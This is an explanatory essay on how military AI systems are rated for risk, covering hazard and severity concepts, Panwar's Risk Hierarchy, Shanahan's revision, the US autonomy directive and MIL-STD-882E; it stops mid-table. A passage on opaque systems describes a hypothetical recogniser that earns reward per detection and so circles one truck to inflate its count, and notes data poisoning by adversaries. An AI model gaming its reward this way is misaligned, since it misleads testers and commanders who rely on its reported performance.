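# Qualitative risk evaluation of AI-enabled military systems: methods and limits

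## What a risk rating of a military AI system is

A risk rating of a military AI system is a judgement of how severe a harm the system could cause and how likely that harm is, given in ordered words or ranks such as "high", "medium" and "low". Armed forces and scholars rate two broad kinds of system this way. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, while decision-support software analyses information and recommends options to a person. Raters use words mostly because they seldom have measured probabilities of failure.

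### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Suppose developers train an armed drone's target recogniser, the software that labels objects in the camera image, on pictures of military trucks in green farmland. An army then flies the drone over a dry region, where dust covers every vehicle and the ambulances share a chassis with army trucks. The recogniser may now label an ambulance as a military truck. This possible mislabelling is the hazard, and the harm is the death of the crew and patients if the drone attacks. The hazard is still there when no ambulance is on the road, or when an operator looks at the picture and refuses to fire, even though nobody gets hurt.

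Risk combines judgements of the harm's severity and likelihood. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in this case several deaths and an attack on a protected medical vehicle. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated amount of use. The amount matters because a one-in-a-thousand chance per flight becomes a near certainty over ten thousand flights. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues call the combination "risk magnitude" in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

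*AI and International Security*, Puscas's catalogue of AI risks for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes two standards bodies' definitions of risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, much as above. The International Organization for Standardization defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under that definition, a drone that misses a real enemy truck is a risk too, and an army that did not count the safety of civilians among its objectives could leave out the ambulance.

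The army can add controls, such as retraining the recogniser on local pictures, keeping the drone away from hospital roads, or making an operator confirm every target. Residual risk is the risk that remains when such controls are in place and working as intended. If operators skip the confirmation under pressure, the real risk is higher than the residual rating.

Risk acceptance is a separate step, in which someone with authority decides that the residual risk is worth taking for the military purpose. Blanchard and colleagues use "risk appetite" for the amount of risk an organisation will take to pursue its aims. Two armies with different risk appetites can therefore agree that the drone's residual risk is "medium" but disagree about whether to field it, and the people in the ambulance have no part in either army's decision.

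Blanchard and colleagues also want assessors to weigh the background knowledge behind a rating by considering how good the data are, whether the assumptions hold, and how far experts agree. A rating of "low" could rest on a thousand flights over dry country or on an afternoon's discussion among engineers, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell which.

### Words, scores and probabilities

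An assessor can express the ambulance risk in three ways. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of assessment | What the assessor writes | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Severity "catastrophic", likelihood "occasional", risk "high" | Judgement, and agreed meanings for the words |
| Semi-quantitative | Severity 4 out of 4; likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 flights | Judgement about which band fits |
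| Quantitative | 0.4 wrongful attacks expected per 100 flights, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 1.5 | Test data, field data or a model |

The words in a qualitative rating form an ordinal scale. "High" is above "medium" and "medium" is above "low", but the two steps are not necessarily equal. An assessor can sort hazards by rank, count the hazards at each rank, find the median rank, or check whether a control moved a hazard to a lower rank. Adding or multiplying the ranks has no sound basis, even when they are written as numbers.

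Suppose, for example, that severity and likelihood each run from 1 to 4. The ambulance hazard gets 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood, and a second hazard, crop damage from hard landings, gets 2 and 3. The products are 4 and 6, so the crop damage looks worse. If the four severity ranks are relabelled 1, 2, 5 and 20, their order is unchanged, so the new labels are as legitimate as the old. But the products become 20 and 6, and the ambulance hazard now looks worse. Ranks alone are enough to compare two hazards only when one is at least as high as the other on both scales. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which pairing is worse. Many organisations record those decisions in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level to each pairing of severity and likelihood.

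### Weapons, decision support and the human's place

States discuss autonomous weapons in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as incendiaries and mines. In the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that it later revised, delegations provisionally characterised an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The category includes weapons whose operators set the target parameters in advance, and weapons that contain no AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some classifications include landmines.

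A decision-support system leaves the decision with a person. It may filter and flag intelligence, forecast enemy troop movements, or nominate targets and rank courses of action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such tools to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees; developers now train many of them on data. They object to the phrase "military AI" because it covers so many kinds of system that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. They add that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself to whether a use is permissible. For the same reason, a rating of "the drone" is hard to interpret if it does not specify the region, target type or mode of control.

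Three terms describe how much control a human has over an attack. With a human in the loop, the drone cannot fire until an operator approves the target, and its recogniser works as decision support. With a human on the loop, the drone fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. It still fits the draft characterisation of an autonomous weapon, because it needs no human input to attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack after activation. Supervision is useful only if the supervisor can intervene, which according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) requires situational awareness, enough time, and a working means of intervening, such as a communication link.

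The same hardware can move between categories. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence system. An operator engages the target in manual mode, while the system does so independently in "auto-fire" mode.

### Why past failures are a poor guide

An assessor rating a mechanical fuze can often rely on the failure rate in past firings, because each new fuze closely resembles earlier ones and works under similar conditions. Both assumptions are weaker for systems that use machine learning.

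The first problem is dependence on training data. A trained recogniser's error rate depends on the conditions in which it is used. A thousand error-free flights over farmland are good evidence of a low error rate over farmland, but weak evidence of how the recogniser will perform in dust. Engineers call a systematic difference between training data and the data encountered in use "distributional shift". Retraining helps if the new data are relevant, complete and accurate, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that many factors on a battlefield can reduce data quality.

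An AI system may also be brittle, meaning that its performance collapses outside familiar conditions instead of declining slowly. Good results up to the edge of the tested range give little warning of this. Puscas gives the example of a ship-recognition system that was trained on thousands of varied images but may still fail when the weather changes. She also describes a hypothetical surveillance drone near a contested border that has learned to navigate from real and simulated trips. Its vision system fails over cluttered terrain of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone strays into a neighbouring country's airspace at a tense moment. She notes research in which some newer systems, including large language models, generalise better, though this ability brings its own safety problems and testing needs.

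Neural networks are also opaque. Engineers can take apart a failed fuze and find the broken piece, but they have few methods of working out when and how a neural network will fail. A network can also score well in tests despite having learned the wrong thing. Puscas describes a ground vehicle whose navigation system has come to associate trees with warehouses because the two happened to appear together. She also imagines a recogniser that earns a reward for each military truck it detects, and so circles one small area and detects the same truck repeatedly. It would seem to perform well if testers looked only at the number of detections. According to Blanchard and Bruun, people sometimes notice faults in AI systems only after significant harm.

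Finally, the system may change after fielding. Developers issue updates, and some weapons could keep learning on the battlefield. Blanchard and colleagues observe that such learning can improve performance while making behaviour harder to predict. In its December draft, the GGE on LAWS says that states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. It also says that states should review any modification that significantly affects targeting. Adversaries change the conditions too, for instance by poisoning data. After each of these changes, the old failure record describes a somewhat different system or setting.

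Unpredictability has bounds because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do. A drone with one small munition and a short range cannot destroy a town, however badly its recogniser performs. Severity is therefore often easier to rate than likelihood, at least for weapons. Assessors use words instead of numbers because they lack a trustworthy estimate of likelihood.

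### Where the demand for ratings came from

Diplomats asked for risk assessment before anyone had agreed how to do it. CCW states adopted ten guiding principles in 2018, added an eleventh in 2019 and endorsed the full set that November, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. The principle on risk, paragraph (g), dates from 2018, since the campaign group Article 36 (2019) identified paragraph (c) as the only addition in 2019. Under the version that the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2019) endorsed, anyone who builds emerging technology into a weapon should assess the risks and act to reduce them at every stage, from design through testing to deployment. States attached no scale, method or threshold to the principle.

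The United States said in a statement to the group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), that the assessments let a state weigh benefits against risks, adjust a weapon as research proceeds, and teach commanders and operators about its limits and likely effects.

The EU AI Act has risk tiers for civil AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, but these tiers do not cover systems used only for military purposes. The European Union's *Recital 26* (2024), in the Act's preamble, explains that rules should match the intensity and scope of the risk, with a ban on certain unacceptable practices, requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency duties for certain others. (The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the high-risk duties.) Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security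 Exception*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Union's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the exemption applies whatever kind of entity does the work, so it covers a private maker of military drones as well as a ministry.

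Blanchard and colleagues doubt that a civil scheme would transfer to military systems, because armed conflict has different risk thresholds for combatants and for everyone else. They wrote their own proposal because they found no existing framework for assessing the risks of autonomous weapons.

Negotiators have since said more about mitigation. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the expert group's chair presented a consensus report with risk mitigation measures for various stages of a weapon's life, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the review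 conference agreed in November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. For now, each state chooses its own way of rating risk.

### Who uses a rating

A designer uses a rating to decide which controls to build. If the ambulance hazard is rated "high", the designer may fund local training images or a confirmation step before funding longer range. A tester with limited flying hours uses the rating to decide what to test the system on, in this case dusty vehicles with an army chassis.

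The legal reviewer instead determines whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes such reviews as an opportunity to consider risk assessments as well. The rating can inform the review, but a weapon rated "medium" can still be unlawful.

A commander decides whether to use this drone in a particular place on a particular day, and with what restrictions on area, duration and targets. A regulator, or the ministry official who fills that role, decides which systems to forbid, which to allow under conditions and which to leave alone. A rating can mislead when it passes from one of these people to another. The designer rated the risk "low" assuming the drone would be used over farmland, but a commander in the dry region who receives only the word "low" cannot know that.

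### The positions and the points in dispute

Some authors hold that ordered ratings are the practical way to govern these systems. One worked-out proposal, Ravi Panwar's Risk Hierarchy, rates military AI systems by class on five levels. Others want a probability, even a rough one, with its uncertainty stated. A group of safety engineers uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from control instead of failure. It looks for unsafe control actions, which can occur even when every part works as designed. Advocates of prohibition hold that some weapons should not be used, whatever their rating. The ICRC (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, while Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions.

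These camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether ratings put risks in the right order, and whether two assessors would give the same drone the same rank. The second is whether decision support deserves a lower rating than a weapon because a person stands between the output and the attack, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The third concerns emergent hazards, which arise from interaction among systems, people and adversaries and are not visible in any one part. The fourth is whether a rating changes what armed forces approve and field.

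## Sorting systems into risk classes by their features

A class rating gives one risk level to a whole kind of weapon. The assessor sets the level from a few of the system's features, such as whether it can attack without a person's approval or carries a nuclear warhead. Ravi Panwar, a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army's signals corps, built his Risk Hierarchy this way and describes it as perhaps the first such model for military AI.

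### The case for rating by class

The main advantage of sorting systems by their features is that the assessor needs no failure data. An army with a new drone may not know how often its recognition software mistakes ambulances for trucks, but it knows whether the drone needs an operator's approval to fire, whether the software keeps learning in the field, and what warhead it carries. Panwar ranks systems by how severe the consequences of a malfunction or other unintended behaviour would be. Features such as autonomy stand in for the likelihood of such behaviour, which nobody has measured.

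A ministry can also rate a weapon before it is built. If a design team finds out early that continued learning after deployment would put its drone in the forbidden class, it can drop the feature during design. Panwar's top level covers weapons that he hopes nobody has built.

Third, Panwar thinks the UN talks on autonomous weapons have failed to reach consensus partly because delegations usually discuss all AI-enabled weapons as one category, which hides where they disagree. With a list of classes, they could debate a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons without also deciding what to do about missile defence. He suggests that states first agree on the general approach, then start with the least risky systems and move on to riskier ones.

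Risk classes also let an army concentrate its scrutiny on the riskiest systems. In *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Schraagen summarises Panwar's view that applying the same measures to all systems would probably be suboptimal, because they would be too lenient for the most dangerous systems and too strict for the rest. Panwar expects armies to accept such scrutiny out of self-interest, since no commander wants an unpredictable weapon that may hit friendly troops.

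### Panwar's levels and parameters

To build the hierarchy, Panwar defines the risk levels, groups military systems into classes, assigns each class to a level, and then links each level to its own set of mitigation measures. In ranking the risks, he considers whether systems might cause violations of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in armed conflict, and whether they might perform unreliably on the battlefield. He assumes that armies mean to use their weapons responsibly, so the model covers malfunction and unpredictability but not deliberate misuse.

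There are five levels:

1. *Unacceptable risk* covers weapons that nobody should develop.
2. *High risk* covers most other fully autonomous weapons, along with swarms and semi-autonomous nuclear weapons.
3. *Medium risk* covers the remaining weapons.
4. *Trust requirements* covers critical decision support, such as software that suggests attack options in a tactical setting.
5. *Negligible risk* covers everything else, including AI for logistics and maintenance. Panwar still wants these systems checked for poor or poisoned data.

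Every weapon therefore ranks above every decision-support system, a premise that automation bias makes open to dispute.

Five parameters sort the weapons into classes.

| Parameter | Possible values | Panwar's reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision loop | Platform-centric, network-centric, swarm | Single platforms can be hard to control, large networks are complex, and swarms can be unpredictable |
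| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, online learning | More autonomy means less human control |
| Type of target | Non-lethal, lethal, human-targeting | The law of war mainly protects people |
| Type of operation | Offensive, defensive | Defensive weapons mostly operate over the user's own territory |
| Destructive potential | Nuclear, non-nuclear | Nuclear weapons cannot satisfy the legal limits on attacks |

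The decision loop is the military "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In a platform-centric weapon such as a tank or an armed drone, the whole loop runs on one vehicle. A network-centric weapon spreads it over sensors, decision nodes and shooters in different places. Panwar treats a swarm as a single platform distributed over many small craft.

Some of his other terms have narrower or wider meanings than usual. "Fully autonomous" includes weapons with a human on the loop, because a supervisor may be unable to intervene in a fast fight. "Online learning" covers only weapons that keep learning in critical functions after deployment, which excludes those that just receive tested software updates. "Non-lethal" means aimed at equipment. A "human-targeting" weapon seeks out people, either particular individuals or combatants in general, so a weapon that attacks a crewed tank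 does not count. "Defensive" applies only to weapons with no offensive use, such as the US Phalanx gun, which protects ships at close range.

Here, as in the UN draft, an autonomous weapon need not contain AI. Schraagen points out that the Phalanx works without AI, and Panwar says the same of the publicised features of the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks enemy radars. Panwar rates the effect of a failure regardless of the technology that caused it, so the hierarchy would assign the same level to a Harpy built from hand-written rules and one built on a neural network.

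### From 108 combinations to ten weapon classes

The parameter values can be combined in 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 ways. Panwar reduces these combinations to ten classes by letting some values override others. For instance, a fully autonomous nuclear weapon is in the same class whether it is a single craft or part of a network. Panwar does not give an order for applying the overriding values. The table below uses one workable order, and each row covers only the combinations not covered by earlier rows.

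| Row | Weapons that the row takes | Combinations | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online-learning weapons | 36 | Unacceptable |
| 2 | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | 18 | Unacceptable |
| 3 | Fully autonomous human-targeting weapons | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons | 18 | High |
| 5 | Swarms | 10 | High |
| 6 | Fully autonomous defensive weapons | 4 | Medium |
| 7 | Fully autonomous platform-centric weapons | 2 | High |
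| 8 | Fully autonomous network-centric weapons | 2 | High for decision nodes, Medium for sensors and shooters |
| 9 | Semi-autonomous weapons | 12 | Medium |

The first row covers 36 combinations because an online-learning weapon can have any of three decision loops, three target types, two types of operation and two destructive potentials. The nine rows yield ten classes because row 8 contains two. Critical and non-critical decision support add two more classes, for a total of twelve.

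Sixty of the 108 combinations of features are Unacceptable, but this does not mean that most weapons are, because many of the combinations describe systems that no army is likely to build, such as a purely defensive nuclear swarm that learns in the field.

Panwar argues that lethal weapons pose a higher legal risk than weapons aimed at equipment, but no class in the table depends on that difference. A fully autonomous drone that attacks only empty radar stations ranks as High, as does one that attacks crewed trucks. Within the target parameter, only "human-targeting" can change a weapon's level.

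He gives different reasons for forbidding each of the three classes. A malfunction in an autonomous nuclear weapon would be catastrophic, and a human should be accountable for using one. An online-learning weapon can learn behaviour that nobody has tested. For human-targeting weapons, he cites the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians and the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule covers them. He favours banning all three classes, though he notes that some people see autonomous nuclear weapons as the ultimate deterrent, that all weapons are unpredictable to some extent, and that the moral case against human-targeting weapons looks weak when armies design weapons to kill people anyway.

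### The Kargu-2 in three different levels

Panwar's main worked example is the STM Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. A 2021 UN report covered its use in Libya in 2020, and Panwar interprets the report as describing the drone hunting down fighters autonomously. He therefore records it as platform-centric, fully autonomous, offensive, non-nuclear and lethal. None of the first six rows applies to such a weapon, so it falls into row 7 and ranks as High.

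Some reports, which others later refuted, said that the Kargu-2 could recognise faces and hunt specific people. That ability would put it in row 3, at the Unacceptable level. Panwar leaves the claim out of his rating, but his definition of human-targeting also covers weapons that seek out combatants as a class, so a Kargu-2 that autonomously chased soldiers retreating on foot would be Unacceptable even if it could not recognise faces.

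According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the manufacturer, STM, disputes the description of the Kargu-2 as fully autonomous and states that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full. If STM is right, the drone belongs in row 9 and ranks as Medium.

So the Kargu-2 could belong to any of the three weapon levels, depending on which account of it is true. An assessor can classify it without a failure rate but needs to know what it was doing in Libya, which is disputed.

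### Cases that the classes do not settle

Panwar applied the model to more than 25 existing weapons and seven notional or generic ones. He published one example for each of the ten weapon classes. Four examples are generic and six are named systems, including the Kargu-2, Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon torpedo (rated High), Israel's Iron Dome missile defence (Medium) and Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone (Medium).

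Two of the published entries contradict each other. Panwar records both the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a US uncrewed jet, and a drone swarm that Israel used against Hamas as fully autonomous, offensive, non-nuclear, lethal swarms. Yet he ranks the Valkyrie as High and the Israeli swarm as Medium, because he files the Israeli swarm under "sensors and shooters" of a network-centric weapon. His own rules put armed swarms at High. He may have meant to record the Israeli drones as network-centric, and he acknowledges that some of his values may be wrong. Even with that correction, his five parameters would not be enough to place the drones, because none of them records whether the assessor is rating a weapon's decision nodes or its sensors and shooters.

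A second problem arises when two exceptions apply at once. Full autonomy normally means High, a human target raises the level to Unacceptable, and a purely defensive role lowers it to Medium. Panwar names South Korea's SGR-A1, a static robot sentry, as an example of a purely defensive weapon. If an army set such a sentry to fire without operator approval at anyone who crosses a line, both exceptions would seem to apply, and Panwar does not say which takes precedence. In the table above, the human-target exception does. An army could rate the same sentry two levels lower by reversing that order, or by arguing that a sentry waits for people and does not "seek" them.

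The line between a weapon and decision support is also unclear. For example, software might receive drone pictures, pick a target and, once an officer approves, send the target to an artillery battery. It could be classed as the decision node of a semi-autonomous network-centric weapon, which is Medium, or as a critical decision-support system, which is one level lower. If the officer's approval is no longer required, the software becomes the decision node of a fully autonomous weapon and ranks as High. Just Security raises a similar difficulty for US policy over what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps.

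The classes also distinguish severity only coarsely, although they are supposed to reflect it. Destructive potential is rated only as nuclear or non-nuclear, so a drone with a grenade gets the same rating as a missile that can sink a ferry. If both are fully autonomous and the drone targets people, the drone ranks above the missile, even though a mistake by the missile could kill hundreds. That order may be defensible on moral grounds, but it is not based on the damage a malfunction would do.

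Panwar's discussion of target descriptions suggests another parameter. A human can give a weapon one radar's electronic signature, or a broader description such as enemy tanks in a given area within a given time. Panwar thinks "any enemy tank" anywhere in the battlespace would leave the machine more freedom than a responsible state should accept. The breadth of the description, the size of the area and the length of the mission all affect how likely a wrong attack is, but the rating includes none of them. Two fully autonomous drones receive the same rating even if one looks for a single radar for ten minutes and the other looks for any tank for a week.

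### Autonomy is hard to see and easy to change

Autonomy affects the risk level more than any other parameter. Panwar concedes that outsiders may be unable to observe it, and that an army can easily change it because it is usually implemented in software. He concludes that only the developer or user would know a system's actual risk level.

Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the US company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Panwar would rate them High, either as fully autonomous weapons or as swarms. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision to attack. Under that condition, drones operated singly would rank as Medium. By this account, system design and operating procedure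 together keep the drones from acting as autonomously as they technically could. Where procedure is the only restraint, a commander could raise the weapon's risk level by changing an order.

Risk classes are hard to verify, which weakens the diplomatic argument for them. States can agree that fully autonomous human-targeting weapons are unacceptable, but an inspector looking at a drone on a runway could not tell whether it belonged to that class. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, can be identified physically. A treaty based on classes would have to rely on access to software, records of attacks, or trust. The argument for classes is stronger when a country rates its own weapons, since its reviewers can demand to see the software and the operating procedures.

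### What placing the weapons proves

Panwar calls his exercise with the existing weapons a validation. It usefully shows that an assessor can give almost any weapon a level, but it has no independent measure of harm to compare with the levels. For example, the Kargu-2 ranks above the Bayraktar TB2 because the rules put full autonomy above semi-autonomy, but the exercise does not show that the Kargu-2 kills more civilians per mission.

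A real test would compare rates of wrongful attacks and other failures across the classes, but most of the records needed are not publicly available. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a US Senate committee has proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of them. The comparison would still be hard to interpret. If armies put their strictest controls on High weapons, those weapons might have fewer accidents than Medium ones even if the classes ranked the uncontrolled risks correctly.

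The fourth step of the method is also incomplete. Panwar says a hierarchy of risk levels is meaningful only if each level has its own mitigation measures, but he offers only considerations for these and leaves the full set for later. He says Unacceptable weapons should not be developed, and codes of conduct may suffice for Negligible systems. He thinks rigorous testing should be adequate for AI that only recognises objects or guides a munition. Systems that decide autonomously to engage, and armed swarms, need stringent measures at every stage of the life cycle. Critical decision support may require AI that can explain its outputs, but he notes that the techniques for this are immature, so commanders will need training in the meantime.

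### What the hierarchy leaves out

The hierarchy covers only weapons that operate physically on land, at sea, in the air or in space. Panwar excludes cyber weapons, electromagnetic weapons and weapons that act on people's thinking, although he considers their risks significant.

Panwar also confines the model to armed conflict. Terrorist use would need different parameters, such as how easily a technology spreads and how useful it would be to an attacker. A small armed drone that works perfectly could be the worst case there. "Grey zone" operations, which fall between peace and open war, would also need their own parameters. Panwar expects these operations to take place mostly in international waters and space, where there are few civilians, and sees accidental escalation as the main risk. For example, a ship's automatic defensive gun ranks as Medium partly because it is unlikely to hit civilians,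 but during a standoff at sea it could fire on another state's aircraft and start a war.

The risk levels also leave out benefits, which a minister would need to consider when deciding on a system. An autonomous system might protect soldiers or hit its targets more accurately than the weapon it replaces, and Panwar suggests that a future model should weigh such gains against the risks.

### Shanahan's version

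Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, published a revised version of Panwar's hierarchy in 2024. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, he explains that people with military, diplomatic, intelligence, legal and weapon-design backgrounds refined the original in a series of Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks whose participants do not negotiate for their governments. Shanahan, Panwar and three colleagues presented the framework in February 2023 at the first global summit on responsible military AI, in the Netherlands. Shanahan had found no formal risk management architecture for AI-enabled military systems in the United States or elsewhere.

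He keeps the five levels and the division between weapons and decision support. He adds remotely controlled weapons to the autonomy scale and introduces reversibility, or whether a weapon's effects can be undone. Jamming a radar for an hour and blowing it up both put it out of action, but only the jamming is reversible.

The larger change is that features alone no longer determine the risk level. Shanahan also wants assessors to consider how predictable, reliable, explainable, transparent and biased the system is, then put the risk in context by considering urgency, military need, the readiness of the technology and its users, opportunity costs and possible unintended consequences. This addresses one complaint about Panwar's classes, because a drone that is safe over farmland could now receive a higher level in a dry region full of ambulances. But it gives up much of what made classes attractive.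 Reliability is hard to judge without test data, so an assessor can no longer determine the level from a drawing. Shanahan also gives no rule for weighing the factors, so two careful assessors could reach different levels without either making a mistake.

His top level is also different. It contains weapons that the overwhelming majority of states and militaries believe, after a benefit-risk analysis, should not be used or even developed, either temporarily or permanently. His standard example is AI that replaces human judgement in deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons that learn in the field and allow no human intervention could also qualify. He does not list human-targeting weapons at this level, and he says that other autonomous systems, including lethal ones, would normally be High or Medium. A fully autonomous drone that hunts soldiers is therefore forbidden in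 the first version but permitted in the second.

The top level takes benefits into account, which combines how large a risk is with whether the gain justifies taking it. These judgements are easier to check separately. If two weapons endangered the same number of civilians, the more useful one might escape the top level. The hierarchy is also somewhat circular if states want to use it to decide what to ban, because Shanahan places a weapon in the top level when most states already oppose it.

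### Two categories in US policy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses features for the more limited purpose of determining which weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It assigns no risk levels, but Panwar sees this approval requirement as the beginnings of a risk-based scheme with two categories.

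Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against equipment only;
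- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Other autonomous weapons need the review, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary acquisition process. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover most decision-support software.

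The U.S. Department of Defense added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles in 2023. Its earlier wording covered only the local defence of manned installations and platforms. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as its weapon defends the robot and fires only at equipment. He also asked how such a robot compares in risk and defensive value with a submarine-hunting drone or a huge swarm, and two categories offer little help in making that comparison.

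The three schemes often disagree about the same system.

| System | Panwar | Shanahan | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drone that attacks vehicles | High | High | Senior review |
| Autonomous drone that hunts soldiers | Unacceptable | Normally High or Medium | Senior review |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Medium | Medium | Exempt |
| Swarm whose operator selects every target | High | Depends on the assessment | Exempt |
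| Software that plans attacks | Trust requirements | Critical decision support | Outside the directive |

Panwar and the directive differ most clearly on the swarm. Panwar gives it a high risk level because he worries about how its members behave together, whereas the directive exempts it because a person selects the targets.

The directive is stricter than Panwar's model about weapons that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Such a weapon needs the senior review even if its users plan to stay in the semi-autonomous mode. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. An army that took its farmland drone to a dry region might therefore need a new review, while the drone's class would not change under Panwar's scheme. The directive's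 weak point is that it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its designers and users intend it to do, so a drone that could select its own targets may still be exempt if nobody intends it to.

Classification also depends on what counts as selecting a target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. The U.S. Department of Defense says that a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks, or whether doing so would make them an autonomous weapon that nobody has reviewed.

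The Pentagon may redraw these categories. A presidential memorandum in 2026 ordered it to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security. The Senate committee's draft, finished in June 2026, would write the existing review into law and forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would do. Nuclear launch is the only use that Panwar, Shanahan and the committee would all rule out. Software that only recommends nuclear targets would still be classed as decision support, two or more levels below the weapons it helps to aim.

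## Scoring severity, likelihood and software control

Panwar gives one risk level to a whole class of weapons. System safety engineers instead rate each hazard of a particular system, so one drone can have a High hazard in its target recogniser and a Low one in its landing gear. The US armed forces do this under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually called MIL-STD-882E. The UK has its own rating for military AI, and the Department of Defense also offers a voluntary guide that works differently from both.

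### The case for a common procedure

MIL-STD-882E gives specialists in fields such as explosives, toxic fluids, software and crew fatigue a single scale for scoring risk, so that a manager with money for one repair can compare a battery fire with an attack on an ambulance. The Department of Defense also wants the specialists to coordinate, because a fix in one discipline may create a hazard in another. Sealing a drone's electronics against dust, for example, could make its battery overheat.

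The procedure has eight steps. Engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risks, list possible controls, put the chosen ones in place and verify that they work. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the programme office keeps looking for new hazards for as long as the system exists.

Everything goes into a hazard log. The entry for the ambulance hazard would hold the initial rating, the manager's target rating, the controls, the evidence that they work, and the acceptance decision. The initial rating stays fixed as a baseline, so an engineer who joins the programme ten years later can see how much of the final rating depends on the controls.

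A separate Pentagon instruction defines who may accept a risk, and they must do so before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. One system may need several acceptances, such as one for a test over an empty range and another for fielding. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree, but civilians who live where the drone will fly have no such representative.

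The Pentagon has considered replacing its system safety standard with a civil one, since US law requires agencies to use civil standards where practical. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that a joint working group identified 31 candidates, found only one viable, and rejected it in December 2022. That standard had no mandatory risk matrix, did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard, and lacked sufficient criteria for tracking hazards.

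### Severity, probability and the matrix

Engineers start with the severity of the "mishap" that a hazard could cause, meaning an unintended event that does harm.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
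| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
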